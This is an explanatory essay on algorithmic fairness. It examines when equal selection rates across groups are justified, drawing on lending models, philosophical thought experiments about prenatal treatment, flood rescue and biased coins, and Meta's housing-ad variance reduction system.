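Liu and colleagues call the graph of such figures an outcome curve. It rises while new borrowers are likely enough to repay, and then falls. If the lender approves too many people, the group can end up with a lower average score than if nobody had received a loan.

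How far they go depends partly on the size of the groups. Suppose that 80 in every 100 members of the majority have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 20 have a 40% chance. Without a constraint, the bank approves 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority. If it has to approve the same share of each group, and the minority makes up a third of applicants, the most profitable share is 40%. The minority's average score then rises by 12 points instead of 10.5, while the majority's approvals are halved and its average gain drops from 42 points to 21.

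If the minority makes up only a tenth of applicants, the bank would rather accept losses on the minority than turn away good customers in the majority. It approves 80% of each group, and the minority's average score falls by 12 points. Liu and colleagues prove that the same danger arises whenever a disadvantaged group is small enough, because independence then pushes its approval rate close to the one that suits the majority.

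### Results with American credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white people, weighted as 18% and 82% of the population. The data also recorded who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months, so they could estimate the chance of repayment at each score.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring independence lowered the Black group's average score. Unconstrained lending and equal true positive rates did not lower it, and their effects on the group were similar. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, independence no longer lowered the average. Without a constraint, such a bank lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. It therefore rejects many people who would benefit from a loan,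 so a constraint that increases approvals can help more of them.

Liu and colleagues show that requiring equal true positive rates can give a disadvantaged group fewer loans than an unconstrained bank would, particularly when inequality within the group is high. Independence cannot have this effect if the unconstrained bank approves a smaller share of that group than of the other group.

The credit scores are real, but the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and the result depends on them. The model also covers only one round of lending and leaves out any harm from being rejected. Someone who is refused a car loan, for example, may lose her job because she can't get to work. Liu and colleagues note that such harms can be added to the model and would matter where a rejection greatly reduces a person's chances of later success.

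Measurement bias makes independence less likely to do harm. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends too little to that group, so more of the people it adds to satisfy independence will repay. In Binns's example, these borrowers include the women whom lenient clerks would have excused. The cause of a gap therefore affects the women's later finances as well as the moral argument.

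Liu and colleagues also propose dropping the fairness constraint and asking the bank to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as it can without giving up more than a set amount of profit. In the invented example, the bank could approve 40% of the minority and still approve 80% of the majority. The minority would gain 12 points, as much as under the best common rate, and the majority would lose nothing. The bank would give up only its small profit on the minority. This policy violates independence, but it is better for applicants than either of the common rates the bank would have chosen.

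It does require the bank to predict how loans affect people. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers an algorithm for this kind of problem that keeps the chance of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect below a limit the user chooses. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, such methods estimate a new policy's effects by reweighting data on what happened after earlier decisions. They therefore need records of how borrowers fared, which a lender will not have for people it has always turned away.

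### Constraints that leave both groups worse off

Lily Hu and Yiling Chen examine how fairness constraints affect welfare more generally in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020). They study a standard learning algorithm that limits the difference between groups. They find that tightening the limit can make both groups worse off, including the one it is meant to protect, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that a model is better for anyone.

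The invented bank shows how this can happen. So far it has used a different cut-off for each group, but Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, note that American mortgage law forbids different approval rules by race or sex. If the bank has to use one cut-off for everyone, it can equalise approval rates only by approving all applicants or none. If it approved everyone, it would break even on the majority and lose money on the minority, so its most profitable way to satisfy independence is to stop lending. The minority then loses its 10.5 points and the majority loses its 42. If small differences in approval rates were allowed, the bank would be less likely to stop lending altogether, but it could still narrow the gap by lending less.

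Zhang and Hosoi track borrowers' chances of repaying over time instead of their credit scores. In their model, an approved borrower's chance of repaying in future rises by k if she pays on time and falls by ck if she pays late, where c measures how severely lateness sets her back. They prove that under some conditions, any common cut-off that narrows the gap between the groups harms the better-off group. Such a cut-off levels down, because it leaves the worse-off group no better off.

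They therefore consider reducing the penalty c, either for everyone or only for the disadvantaged group. In the invented example, if a default lowered a borrower's score by 50 points instead of 150, approving 80% of the minority would raise the group's average score by 20 points instead of lowering it by 12. A milder entry in a credit file would help only if default itself did less damage, for instance because borrowers could reschedule their debts instead of losing their homes. Single parents with unpredictable costs would probably benefit more from rescheduling than from a lower cut-off, since their difficulty is often timing.

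### When approval changes what people can do

Liu and colleagues take each applicant's chance of repaying as given when the bank decides. Equal selection can do more good in models where people respond to how decision makers treat them. Eidelson describes how exclusion can sustain itself in the job market. People who expect employers to reject them have less reason to acquire skills, which gives employers a reason to keep rejecting them.

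Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury analyse this process in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). Workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers see only an imperfect signal of who has trained. Training is worthwhile if it raises a worker's chance of getting the job enough to cover its cost. Suppose the job is worth $10,000 to her and training costs $5,000. If 90% of trained workers and 30% of untrained ones pass the employer's test, training raises her chance by 60 percentage points, which is worth $6,000, so she trains. If the employer distrusts her group and sets a standard that only 40% of trained workers and 5% of untrained ones would pass, training is worth $3,500 and she does not train. The employer's distrust then proves correct, even though the groups started out the same.

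A rule requiring equal selection rates can break this pattern by making the employer lower the standard, but it can also push the standard too low. If 98% of trained workers and 70% of untrained ones pass, training is worth only $2,800, so she still has no reason to train. Coate and Loury conclude that such a rule may remove the stereotype or preserve it, depending on how employers and workers respond. Borrowers could face similar incentives. A woman has little reason to protect her credit record if she expects every bank to turn her down, or if she expects approval whatever she does.

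Hu and Chen reach a more hopeful result in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018). They divide the labour market into temporary and permanent jobs, and require independence only for the temporary ones. Workers from the disadvantaged group can build records of good work in those jobs, which also improve the group's reputation. Employers filling permanent jobs can then hire whomever they like. Liu and colleagues report that this provably leads to an equitable long-term equilibrium in the permanent market.

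A comparable policy in lending might be to approve small first loans at equal rates across groups, since a default on these does limited damage, and then base larger loans on each borrower's repayment record. This could help people who can repay but have had no chance to show it. It would do less for a single parent whose costs remain unpredictable, because a first loan does not change her circumstances.

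Models of lending differ in their long-run results. Zhang and Hosoi contrast Liu and colleagues' results with those of Williams and Kolter, who changed the rule for how loans affect borrowers. In Williams and Kolter's model, unconstrained lending can increase inequality, while fairness constraints sometimes bring the groups together. Zhang and Hosoi also cite work finding that giving the disadvantaged group a boost, or improving its starting position, is often more effective than constraining the lender.

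All these results come from theory and simulation. Zhang and Hosoi used American mortgage data, but like Liu and colleagues they had to assume how a repaid loan or a late payment changes a borrower's prospects. None of these studies followed real borrowers after a bank had equalised its approval rates. A lender could test whether independence would help a particular group by approving randomly selected applicants just below its usual cut-off and comparing their finances some years later with those of similar applicants it had rejected.

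## Thought experiments: prenatal treatment, flood rescue and biased coins

Hospitals and lenders face several problems at once, such as faulty records, unjust circumstances and limited money, so it is hard to tell which of them makes independence right or wrong. Philosophers avoid this difficulty by inventing cases and stipulating the facts. Hertweck and colleagues devised two cases to test the extended rule, which requires independence if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Neither case involves measurement bias. Independence seems wrong in the prenatal case, where the rule requires it, and right in the flood case, where the rule does not.

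### Prenatal treatment

In one thought experiment, a congenital disorder causes severe pain and greatly shortens life. All children start with the same risk, but the risk rises if the mother breathes in certain pollutants during pregnancy. Society consists of a green group and an orange group. Employers discriminate against green women, so many of them are poor and can afford to live only near chemical factories. As a result, their children develop the disorder more often.

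Doctors can cure the disorder with an expensive treatment that works only before birth. Its side effect is a migraine about once a month. The treatment makes a child who would otherwise have the disorder much better off and any other child worse off. The doctors have a test that always correctly predicts which children will have the disorder.

The conditions of the extended rule hold. Hertweck and colleagues treat potential as fixed at conception, so the groups have equal potential, and pollution during pregnancy is an unjust form of life's bias. The rule therefore requires the doctors to treat the same share of each group. If they follow the test instead, they will treat a larger share of the green group.

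Suppose 30 of every 1,000 green children and 10 of every 1,000 orange children would have the disorder. Doctors who follow the test treat exactly those 40. If they treat only 10 from each group, they leave 20 green children with the disorder. If they treat 30 from each, they give 20 healthy orange children migraines.

Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has a moral claim against the unequal rates, not even a weak one that other people's interests outweigh, because nobody has any reason to prefer a different distribution. Every child who needs the treatment gets it, and no child suffers from it needlessly. Any departure from the test's results would make somebody worse off and nobody better off.

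This argument goes further than the usual objection that independence reduces accuracy. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, would accept losses for some people if others gained more. Many philosophers reject that reasoning because the losses and gains belong to different people. Hertweck and colleagues instead rely on contractualism, which considers the objections each individual could raise. In this case, a utilitarian and a contractualist reach the same verdict.

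The prenatal treatment case is clearer than hiring because the healthy children whom the doctors treat only to equalise the rates gain nothing. When an employer equalises selection rates by taking on some unqualified people, those people usually get something they want, so they have an interest in independence that somebody has to weigh against the interests of the qualified people who miss out.

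One might object that few decisions are like this, because most people want the job or the loan. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, and that many real decisions harm some of the people they seem to favour. For example, a student may suffer at a university that is too demanding for her, and a parolee who reoffends goes back to prison with a worse record.

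The result also holds when treatment is scarce, but the argument for it changes. Suppose the doctors can treat only 20 of the 40 children who need it, so that every child they leave out now has a claim to treatment. A lottery among the 40 would give each child an even chance, and on average 15 green and 5 orange children would win. Independence would require the doctors to reserve 10 places for each group, so all the sick orange children would get treatment but only a third of the sick green ones would.

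If the test missed a larger share of sick children in the green group than in the orange group, green parents could object to the unequal error rates among sick children, which separation compares and independence does not. Green parents also have a serious grievance about the discrimination and the pollution, but treating fewer of their children would remedy neither.

### Flood rescue

In the flood case, an algorithm designed to save as many lives as possible decides where to send rescue drones after a flood has hit a city and its suburbs. Most orange people live in the densely populated city and most green people in the suburbs. A flight to the city is more likely to save someone, so the algorithm sends drones to the suburbs only after rescuing a large share of the people in the city. Hertweck and colleagues suppose that orange people end up ten times as likely as green people to survive.

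The following numbers produce that ratio. The flood strands 1,000 orange people in the city and 1,000 green people in the suburbs, and the rescuers have 70 flights. Each of the first 56 flights to the city saves five people. After that, only hard-to-reach people remain there, and each further flight saves one. Each flight to the suburbs saves two.

| Plan | Flights to city | Flights to suburbs | Orange people saved | Green people saved | Total saved |
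|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 56 | 14 | 280 | 28 | 308 |
| Save at least 5% of each group | 45 | 25 | 225 | 50 | 275 |
| Send equal numbers of flights | 35 | 35 | 175 | 70 | 245 |
| Give equal chances of rescue | 20 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for independence here. Differences in merit, need or responsibility could justify unequal chances of survival, but the people in the flood don't differ in these ways. So those in sparsely populated areas should have the same chance of survival as everyone else.

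This argument does not depend on any of the extended rule's conditions. Hertweck and colleagues suppose that people are born with different dispositions to live in cities or suburbs, so the groups do not have equal potential. There is no measurement error, and nobody has forced green people out of the city. The groups live apart for innocent reasons. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that even a mild preference for neighbours from one's own group can produce segregation over time.

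The argument's success depends on how much it is meant to show. In the table, equal chances save 72 more green people but 180 fewer orange people, which is 108 fewer lives overall. An orange person who drowns under that plan needed rescue just as much as anyone in the suburbs. Hertweck and colleagues admit this example is less robust than the prenatal one. They accept that saving more lives is a moral reason to favour the city, and they conclude that the best algorithm would fall somewhere between saving the most lives and achieving full independence.

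The counterexample still holds despite this concession, because they count partial enforcement as a way of using independence. But the concession limits what the case shows. There is no reason to equalise treatment rates in the prenatal case, whereas in the flood case there is a reason to bring the groups' chances closer together and a strong reason not to equalise them completely.

The case also shows that a decision maker has to choose what to equalise. An auditor who counted flights would approve the plan that sends 35 to each area, although it leaves orange people two and a half times as likely to survive. The argument from equal need concerns the chance of rescue, so it does not support that plan. It also does not support every way of equalising those chances. The rescuers could make them almost equal by sending 14 flights to the suburbs and 6 to the city and grounding the other drones,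 which would save 58 people in all. This is levelling down, and nobody in the suburbs would be better off than under the plan that saves the most lives.

The relevance of the groups is also unclear. Suppose half of each group lived in the city. The plan that saves the most lives would then rescue about 15% of each group and satisfy independence. But people in the suburbs would still have only a 2.8% chance of rescue, and they could still say they needed it as much as anyone else. Hertweck and colleagues' reasoning seems to support the claim of every suburban resident, green or orange. In the original example, independence helps these residents only because the groups live in different places.

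### Who benefits from the decision

The extended rule depends only on what caused the difference between groups. But independence is wrong in the prenatal case even though an injustice caused the difference, and there is still a reason for independence in the flood case, where no injustice was involved. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the morality of a fairness criterion also depends on how decisions distribute benefits and harms.

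Weerts and colleagues therefore add a further stage, the utility space, to the sequence of potential, ability, measurement and decision. It contains the benefit or harm that each person gets from the decision. They use "utility" for whatever an egalitarian would want to distribute equally, and do not propose to maximise its total, as a utilitarian would.

Sometimes the decision alone determines the benefit. If all the candidates for a job are qualified enough to gain from an interview, equal interview rates give the groups equal benefits. In other cases the benefit also depends on what the person is like, as with medical treatment that harms the healthy. The same decision can be worth more to one group than to another. An interview matters more to someone who is unemployed, and an unnecessary treatment may do more damage to someone in poor health.

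Weerts and colleagues use this to narrow the extended rule. If the groups have equal potential but unjust circumstances have made them unequal, independence can be justified as long as everyone benefits from a favourable decision. The prenatal case fails this condition. So does their own variant, in which one group gets a deadly disease more often because it lives in areas with few shops selling affordable, nutritious food. Equal rates of diagnosis would deprive members of that group of preventive treatment.

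Even when equal rates would be the right result, forcing a model to produce them may not help anyone. Weerts and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in two groups but often causes no symptoms in one of them. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people in each group have it, and doctors can identify all 50 in one group but only 30 in the other. Equalising treatment rates would mean treating 20 more people in the second group, chosen from the 970 who show no sign of illness. Only 20 of those 970 are ill, so on average the doctors would help fewer than one of them and expose more than 19 healthy people to severe side effects. Hiring is different because extra people chosen at random at least get jobs.

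Weerts and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Equal treatment rates might indicate that doctors are finding the disease equally well in both groups. But an algorithm that must equalise the rates can do so without finding more of the people who are ill.

After measuring the benefits, we still have to decide which distribution is fair. Suppose the prenatal cure benefits a sick child by 10 units, unnecessary treatment harms a healthy child by 1 unit, and correctly leaving a child untreated counts as 0. Per 1,000 children, the perfect test produces 300 units of benefit in the green group and 100 in the orange group. Someone who wanted equal average benefits would have to object to the perfect test. The obvious reply is that green children get more treatment because more of them need it, so a theory of fairness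 has to specify which features justify an unequal distribution.

### Fair equality of chances

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, build a principle around such features. They describe each decision with three variables. U is the benefit or harm to the person. G is the person's group. J, the justifier, measures how far the person has a feature that justifies getting more or less of the benefit, such as need, effort or contribution. Their principle requires that

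E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

for all groups g and g′ and every value j. E stands for the average, so people with the same justifier must have the same average benefit whichever group they belong to.

The principle permits some inequality between people with the same justifier. If a court acquitted more innocent people born on odd dates than innocent people born on even dates, every wrongful conviction would be unjust, but Loi and colleagues do not think the court would be unfair to people born on even dates. They apply the principle only to socially salient groups, those whose membership shapes how people interact in many areas of life. All other influences on the benefit count as luck, and luck must not favour one salient group over another.

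Loi and colleagues show that two familiar tests are special cases of this principle. One is separation, which follows when J is the actual outcome and U is the decision. In their example, a city pays families to keep children in school. If only children who would otherwise drop out have a claim to the money, then among those children the chance of receiving it must be the same for every race, and likewise among children who would stay in school anyway.

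Sufficiency follows when J is the decision and U is the actual outcome. Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and warns the riskier drivers not to race. On one view of warnings, drivers whom the company cleared to race have a claim to safety that drivers who ignored a warning lack. The risk of a fatal crash must then be the same for cleared drivers in every group. Loi and colleagues admit that the moral theory behind this example is unusual.

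They do not derive independence, but it follows in the same way. Suppose no feature justifies unequal outcomes. J then has the same value for everyone and drops out of the equation, leaving

E(U | G = g) = E(U | G = g′).

Suppose also that the benefit is simply the decision, so U equals Ŷ, which is 1 for people who get the favourable decision and 0 for everyone else. The average of Ŷ in a group is the group's selection rate, so the equation becomes

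P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g′),

which is independence. The derivation makes two assumptions, that nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else and that the favourable decision is worth the same to everybody.

The flood case satisfies both assumptions if the decision is the rescue itself. Everyone has an equal claim to rescue, and rescue saves the life of anyone who gets it. Where people live is a matter of luck, and because the groups live apart, this luck favours orange people. If the groups were evenly mixed, luck would favour neither group, and the principle would permit the plan that saves the most lives. Loi and colleagues could still call the low chances of rescue in the suburbs unjust, but they would not call them unfair to a group.

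The prenatal case satisfies neither assumption. Sick children have a claim to treatment that healthy children lack, and the treatment harms healthy children. If J is whether a child would have the disorder, the perfect test satisfies the principle because, in both groups, each sick child gains 10 units and each healthy child gets 0. If the doctors treated 20 children from each group, the average gain among sick green children would fall to 6.7 units, while sick orange children would still gain 10.

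Independence can also follow when people's claims differ, provided that they differ in the same way in every group. A group's average benefit is

E(U | G = g) = Σ P(J = j | G = g) × E(U | G = g, J = j).

If the groups have the same mix of justifiers, the first factor in each term is the same for every group. The principle makes the second factor the same too, so the groups' average benefits must be equal. This applies to the hiring case in which men and women are equally able but a test understates the women's ability. If ability justifies getting the job, a fair employer will select men and women at the same rate. Equal rates don't prove that an employer is fair, because careless selection can also produce them.

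Loi and colleagues call their principle necessary but not sufficient for fairness. A lottery always satisfies it, even where some people clearly deserve the benefit more. The principle also depends on a separate theory of justice to identify J. In the dispute over loans to single mothers, a lender might say that the ability to repay justifies getting a loan. Someone else might say that a woman's claim depends on how well she could have repaid if she had not faced unjust costs. The principle makes it clear that they disagree about J but does not settle who is right.

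### Biased coins

Both counterexamples concern when independence is required. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness never requires a predictor to satisfy independence. He considers eleven statistical criteria, including independence, and claims that a perfectly fair predictor can violate all but one.

The exception is calibration, which requires that, in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out to have the predicted property equals that score. For example, 80% of the people in each group with a risk score of 0.8 must have the property.

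Hedden imagines that people are randomly given coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. Hedden thinks this predictor is plainly fair. It uses the only relevant information, does not use room membership, and is more accurate than any alternative.

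Now suppose the rooms contain the following coins, and that each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label indicates.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
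| Correct predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |

The predictor violates independence because it predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B. It violates separation because the error rates differ between the rooms. Its yes-or-no predictions also violate sufficiency, although its scores are calibrated. This happens because the coins in room A give clearer evidence than those in room B.

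This is a stronger objection to independence than the familiar one about perfect prediction, which applies only when base rates differ. Here, half the coins in each room land heads, so the groups are equal in the property that matters. Satisfying independence would still require changing at least two predictions. The way to do this with the fewest expected mistakes is to predict heads for two people in room B whose coins are labelled 0.4. Each change adds 0.2 to the expected number of mistakes and treats a person differently from others with an identical coin.

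The example shows that unequal selection rates are not unfair in themselves, even between groups with equal base rates. This does not contradict the rules that Hertweck and colleagues examined, because those rules call for independence only where there is biased measurement or an unjust history, and the coins involve neither.

Hedden acknowledges limits to the argument. People do not oppress one another because of the rooms they are in, and a room does not affect how a coin lands, whereas race and sex affect people's lives in many ways. He also thinks real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk. He allows that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, for example because it may show that a predictor relies on group membership.

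Hedden also distinguishes predictions from the decisions people base on them. A fair predictor can contribute to unjust results, and the best remedy may be to change something other than the predictor. He compares this with a congestion charge that weighs heavily on poor drivers. A government could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, a bank could keep a predictor and use different cut-offs for different groups. If nobody can change anything else, Hedden thinks there may be good reason to modify or abandon a predictor that is itself fair. His argument therefore allows for independence as a policy about decisions.

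### Replies to the coin argument

Loi and colleagues reply that the rooms are not socially salient groups. A predictor can be fair to people in rooms A and B while violating a criterion, but it can still be unfair if it violates the same criterion between Black and white people. In one of their examples, courts convict 30% of innocent Black defendants and 20% of innocent white defendants. Most people would find that unfair even if something other than race explained the difference.

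Their examples support separation better than independence, because they compare people who are equally innocent or equally in need. Defending independence in the same way requires a case in which nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. Suppose everyone whose coin is predicted to land heads wins $100. People in room A then win $60 on average and people in room B win $50. If the label on a person's coin justifies the prize, nobody has a complaint, since the rule is the same for every label. If nothing justified the prize and the rooms were socially salient groups, the difference would violate fair equality of chances.

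Another reply is that the coin example relies on perfect labels. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, quotes Marcello Di Bello and Ruobin Gong, who argue that a violation can be harmless under ideal conditions and unfair under realistic ones. Unlike the coin predictor, real predictors do not have everyone's exact chance, and when their scores stop matching people's true risks, unequal results may become a moral problem. This does not restore independence as a requirement for every fair predictor, but it weakens any inference from the coins to courts or banks.

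Stewart also shows that calibration guarantees little. Suppose an algorithm gives three Black defendants a risk score of 2/3 and three white defendants a score of 1/3. Two of the Black defendants and one of the white defendants reoffend, so the scores are calibrated. But the algorithm has only assigned each defendant the reoffense rate of their racial group. The Black defendant who does not reoffend has good reason to complain. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not enough for fairness. In this example, comparing the groups' average scores would prompt someone to investigate, though it would not prove that the algorithm was at fault.

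Stewart proposes judging each criterion by what it would require if it held for every possible way of dividing people into groups. Calibration would then require perfect predictions, and separation would require the same score for everyone with the same actual outcome. Stewart does not apply the method to independence, but independence would require the same score or decision for everybody, because one way of dividing people is to put each person in a group of one.

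That ideal is attractive in the flood case, where rescuing everyone would be best, but in the prenatal case it would mean treating every child or none. This difference fits the condition, derived from fair equality of chances, that independence is appropriate where nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. Stewart regards such ideals as one consideration among several, since a criterion can make sense for a few important groups even if nobody would want to extend it to every group.

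### How departures from justice fall on groups

Theories of justice usually concern individuals, whereas independence compares groups. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) try to explain the connection. A theory of justice describes an ideal distribution among individuals. Real decision makers always fall short of that ideal, and they can do so in a way that harms one group more than another. Hertweck and colleagues argue that group criteria measure whether these shortfalls affect some groups unfairly, not whether the distribution itself is just.

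The examples of a teacher and a bank clerk illustrate the difference. All the students in a class deserve a B, but the teacher gives every member of a small minority a C. Because the minority is small, most students get the right grade and the grades vary little overall. Only a comparison of the groups' averages reveals the bias. The bank clerk decides every loan application by tossing a coin. Many people who could repay are refused loans, so the results are far from just, but comparing averages does not reveal this because approval rates are similar across groups.

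This account fits both earlier cases. With the prenatal test, every child gets the right treatment, so the ideal is met and there are no departures from it to distribute. Hertweck and colleagues hold that no further fairness test is necessary in such a situation. In the flood, the ideal is to rescue everyone, but the rescuers cannot do that, so it makes sense to ask whether the people they leave behind come mostly from one group.

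The right group criterion depends on the theory of justice. An egalitarian who wants equally deserving individuals to get the same benefit should compare the groups' average benefits. A sufficientarian, who wants everyone to have enough, should compare the share of each group that reaches that level. The average can mislead here because it may look sufficient even if 95% of a group falls slightly short of what people need to survive and the other 5% is very rich.

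Comparing groups also leaves open how strictly to equalise them. Hertweck and colleagues discuss "levelling up", a proposal by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell that sets a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. In the flood, rescuers could guarantee each group at least a 5% chance of survival. By the figures in the table, this would save 33 fewer lives than the plan that saves the most, whereas full independence would save 108 fewer. Levelling up would also rule out leaving drones on the ground just to make the groups equal. But it permits a large gap between groups, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks the gap itself is unfair. Hertweck and colleagues say that people can reasonably disagree about this.

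### Fair procedures and just distributions

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of its results. His formal test of a fair procedure is equal predictive values, meaning that predictions are equally reliable in every group, and he calls this requirement indisputable. A lender does not know in advance who will repay, so Hinsch thinks it should judge the risk of a mistake from the prediction, which it does know.

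The coin example poses a problem for Hinsch's requirement. Predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B, so the predictor fails the requirement as well as independence. Hinsch would have to say either that the predictor is unfair to people in room B or that his requirement does not apply to groups like these.

He also rejects the idea of fairness to groups. People, not groups, apply for jobs and loans, and he finds it puzzling how a group could be treated unfairly when none of its members is.

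Hinsch thinks a fair procedure with unequal results can still be unjust if it burdens some people too heavily, or if it adds to an unjust distribution of income and opportunity across society. For instance, a low credit rating caused by frequent moves may do far more damage to someone with little money and education than to a well-paid professional. He also thinks the wrong of discrimination comes from the combined effect of many decisions. A woman rejected by one biased employer can apply elsewhere, but that is little help if nearly all employers share the bias.

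The flood case looks different under this division. If the drones' predictions are equally reliable in the city and the suburbs, the rescuers have met Hinsch's formal test. A suburban resident could still complain about the distribution, since she faces a much greater risk of death than people in the city. She could make that complaint on her own behalf, without claiming that anyone had wronged the green group as a whole.

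Hinsch does support proportional representation among senior managers and political leaders, because their decisions affect everyone and are influenced by their own interests and experience. He argues that people therefore have a claim that the groups they belong to get a fair opportunity to advance their members' interests. This argument applies to positions of power and does not extend to every job or loan.

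Proportional representation in Hinsch's sense means that the mix of groups among leaders matches the population they affect, whereas independence means that the mix among those selected matches the people who applied. Suppose half the population is female, but only 30 of the 100 applicants for ten senior posts are women. A company that satisfies independence will appoint three women. To match the population, it must appoint five, which means selecting about 17% of the women who applied and 7% of the men.

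## Housing advertisements on Meta's platforms

People who never see a housing advertisement may not find out that the home is available. Advertising happens before anyone applies, so there are no applicants to compare the audience with, as there are when an employer appoints people. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed with the US government to make the mix of people who see each housing advertisement closer in sex and race to the mix of people eligible to see it. The system it built is a large-scale attempt to approximate independence.

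### How an auction can favour one group

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults within 15 miles of Chicago, but Meta decides which of those people see the advertisement. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that whenever someone scrolls to a space for an advertisement, all those aimed at that person compete in an auction. The one with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

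total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action, such as a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action. The quality score reflects factors such as how many users have hidden the advertisement.

Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click, and Meta predicts that men will click 3% of the time and women 2% of the time. If we ignore ad quality, the advertisement is worth 6 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 4 cents in an auction for a woman's. If the highest-value competing advertisement is worth 5 cents in both auctions, a difference of one percentage point in predicted clicks means that only men see the landlord's advertisement, even though the landlord chose an audience of both sexes. Women could also be excluded when the predictions are equal, if other advertisers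 bid more to reach them.

Real auctions vary from moment to moment, so exclusion is rarely complete. But Imana and colleagues cite several experiments, the first from 2019, in which advertisements reached audiences skewed by sex or race even though the advertiser had chosen a neutral one.

### The government's complaint

The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019, and the company chose to have a federal court hear the case. The Justice Department sued the company on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. The suit was the Justice Department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*.

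The government objected to three practices. Meta let advertisers use race, sex and other protected attributes to decide who could receive housing advertisements. It offered a tool that searched for users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers and could take protected attributes into account. Its delivery algorithms also relied partly on these attributes to determine who in the audience saw an advertisement. The government argued that Meta had intentionally classified people by protected attributes, and that its algorithms had a disparate impact regardless of Meta's intent.

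Meta denied wrongdoing, and the court made no finding of liability. The company paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act.

Meta had already tried deleting inputs after an earlier settlement with civil rights groups in 2019, when it replaced its tool for finding similar customers with a version that ignored age, gender and ZIP code. Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that found demographic bias in the new version too. The 2022 settlement made Meta stop using the tool for housing advertisements and set a requirement for the results of ad delivery. Deleting inputs could not guarantee that Meta would meet this requirement.

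### What the system equalises

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to develop a Variance Reduction System. For each advertisement and each group, the system compares two ratios, both based on impressions. An impression is one display of an advertisement to one user.

- The **eligible ratio** is a group's share of all the impressions, for any advertisement, that eligible users received in the past 30 days. Eligible users are those who fit the audience the advertiser chose and saw at least one advertisement in that time.
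- The **delivery ratio** is the group's share of the impressions of this particular advertisement.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible, and over the past month each man saw 600 advertisements and each woman saw 400. The eligible ratio is 60% for men and 40% for women. If Meta displays a housing advertisement 1,000 times, 600 of those impressions should go to men and 400 to women. The advertisement then fills the equivalent of 1% of each group's advertising spaces. This applies independence to advertising spaces rather than people, so someone who spends more time on Facebook counts for more.

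The gap between the ratios is the advertisement's variance:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

where the sum runs over the groups. This differs from the usual statistical meaning of "variance". It is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to make the ratios match. If the eligible audience is half male and half female, but 40% of impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would remove it.

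For race, Meta uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. If their eligible ratios are 15%, 20%, 55% and 10%, and their delivery ratios are 25%, 18%, 50% and 7%, the differences add up to 20 percentage points and the variance is again 0.1.

A variance of 0.1 can mean that one group sees an advertisement less often than another, or that it never sees the advertisement. In the example with men and women, men see the advertisement at two thirds of the women's rate. If Black users account for 10% of eligible impressions and never see the advertisement, the variance is also 0.1, because a tenth of the impressions have gone to other groups instead. An advertisement can therefore stay within a 10% limit while completely excluding a small minority. A limit on the ratio of the groups' rates would prevent this.

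Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has to estimate race, which it does by combining surnames with census data for ZIP codes. It assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%, and it adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

### Raising and lowering bids

Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system measures its variance and starts to adjust the landlord's bids through a multiplier in the auction formula. In the earlier example, multiplying the bid by 1.3 when the user is a woman raises the advertisement's value from 4 cents to 5.2 cents. This beats the rival's 5 cents, so women as well as men see the advertisement.

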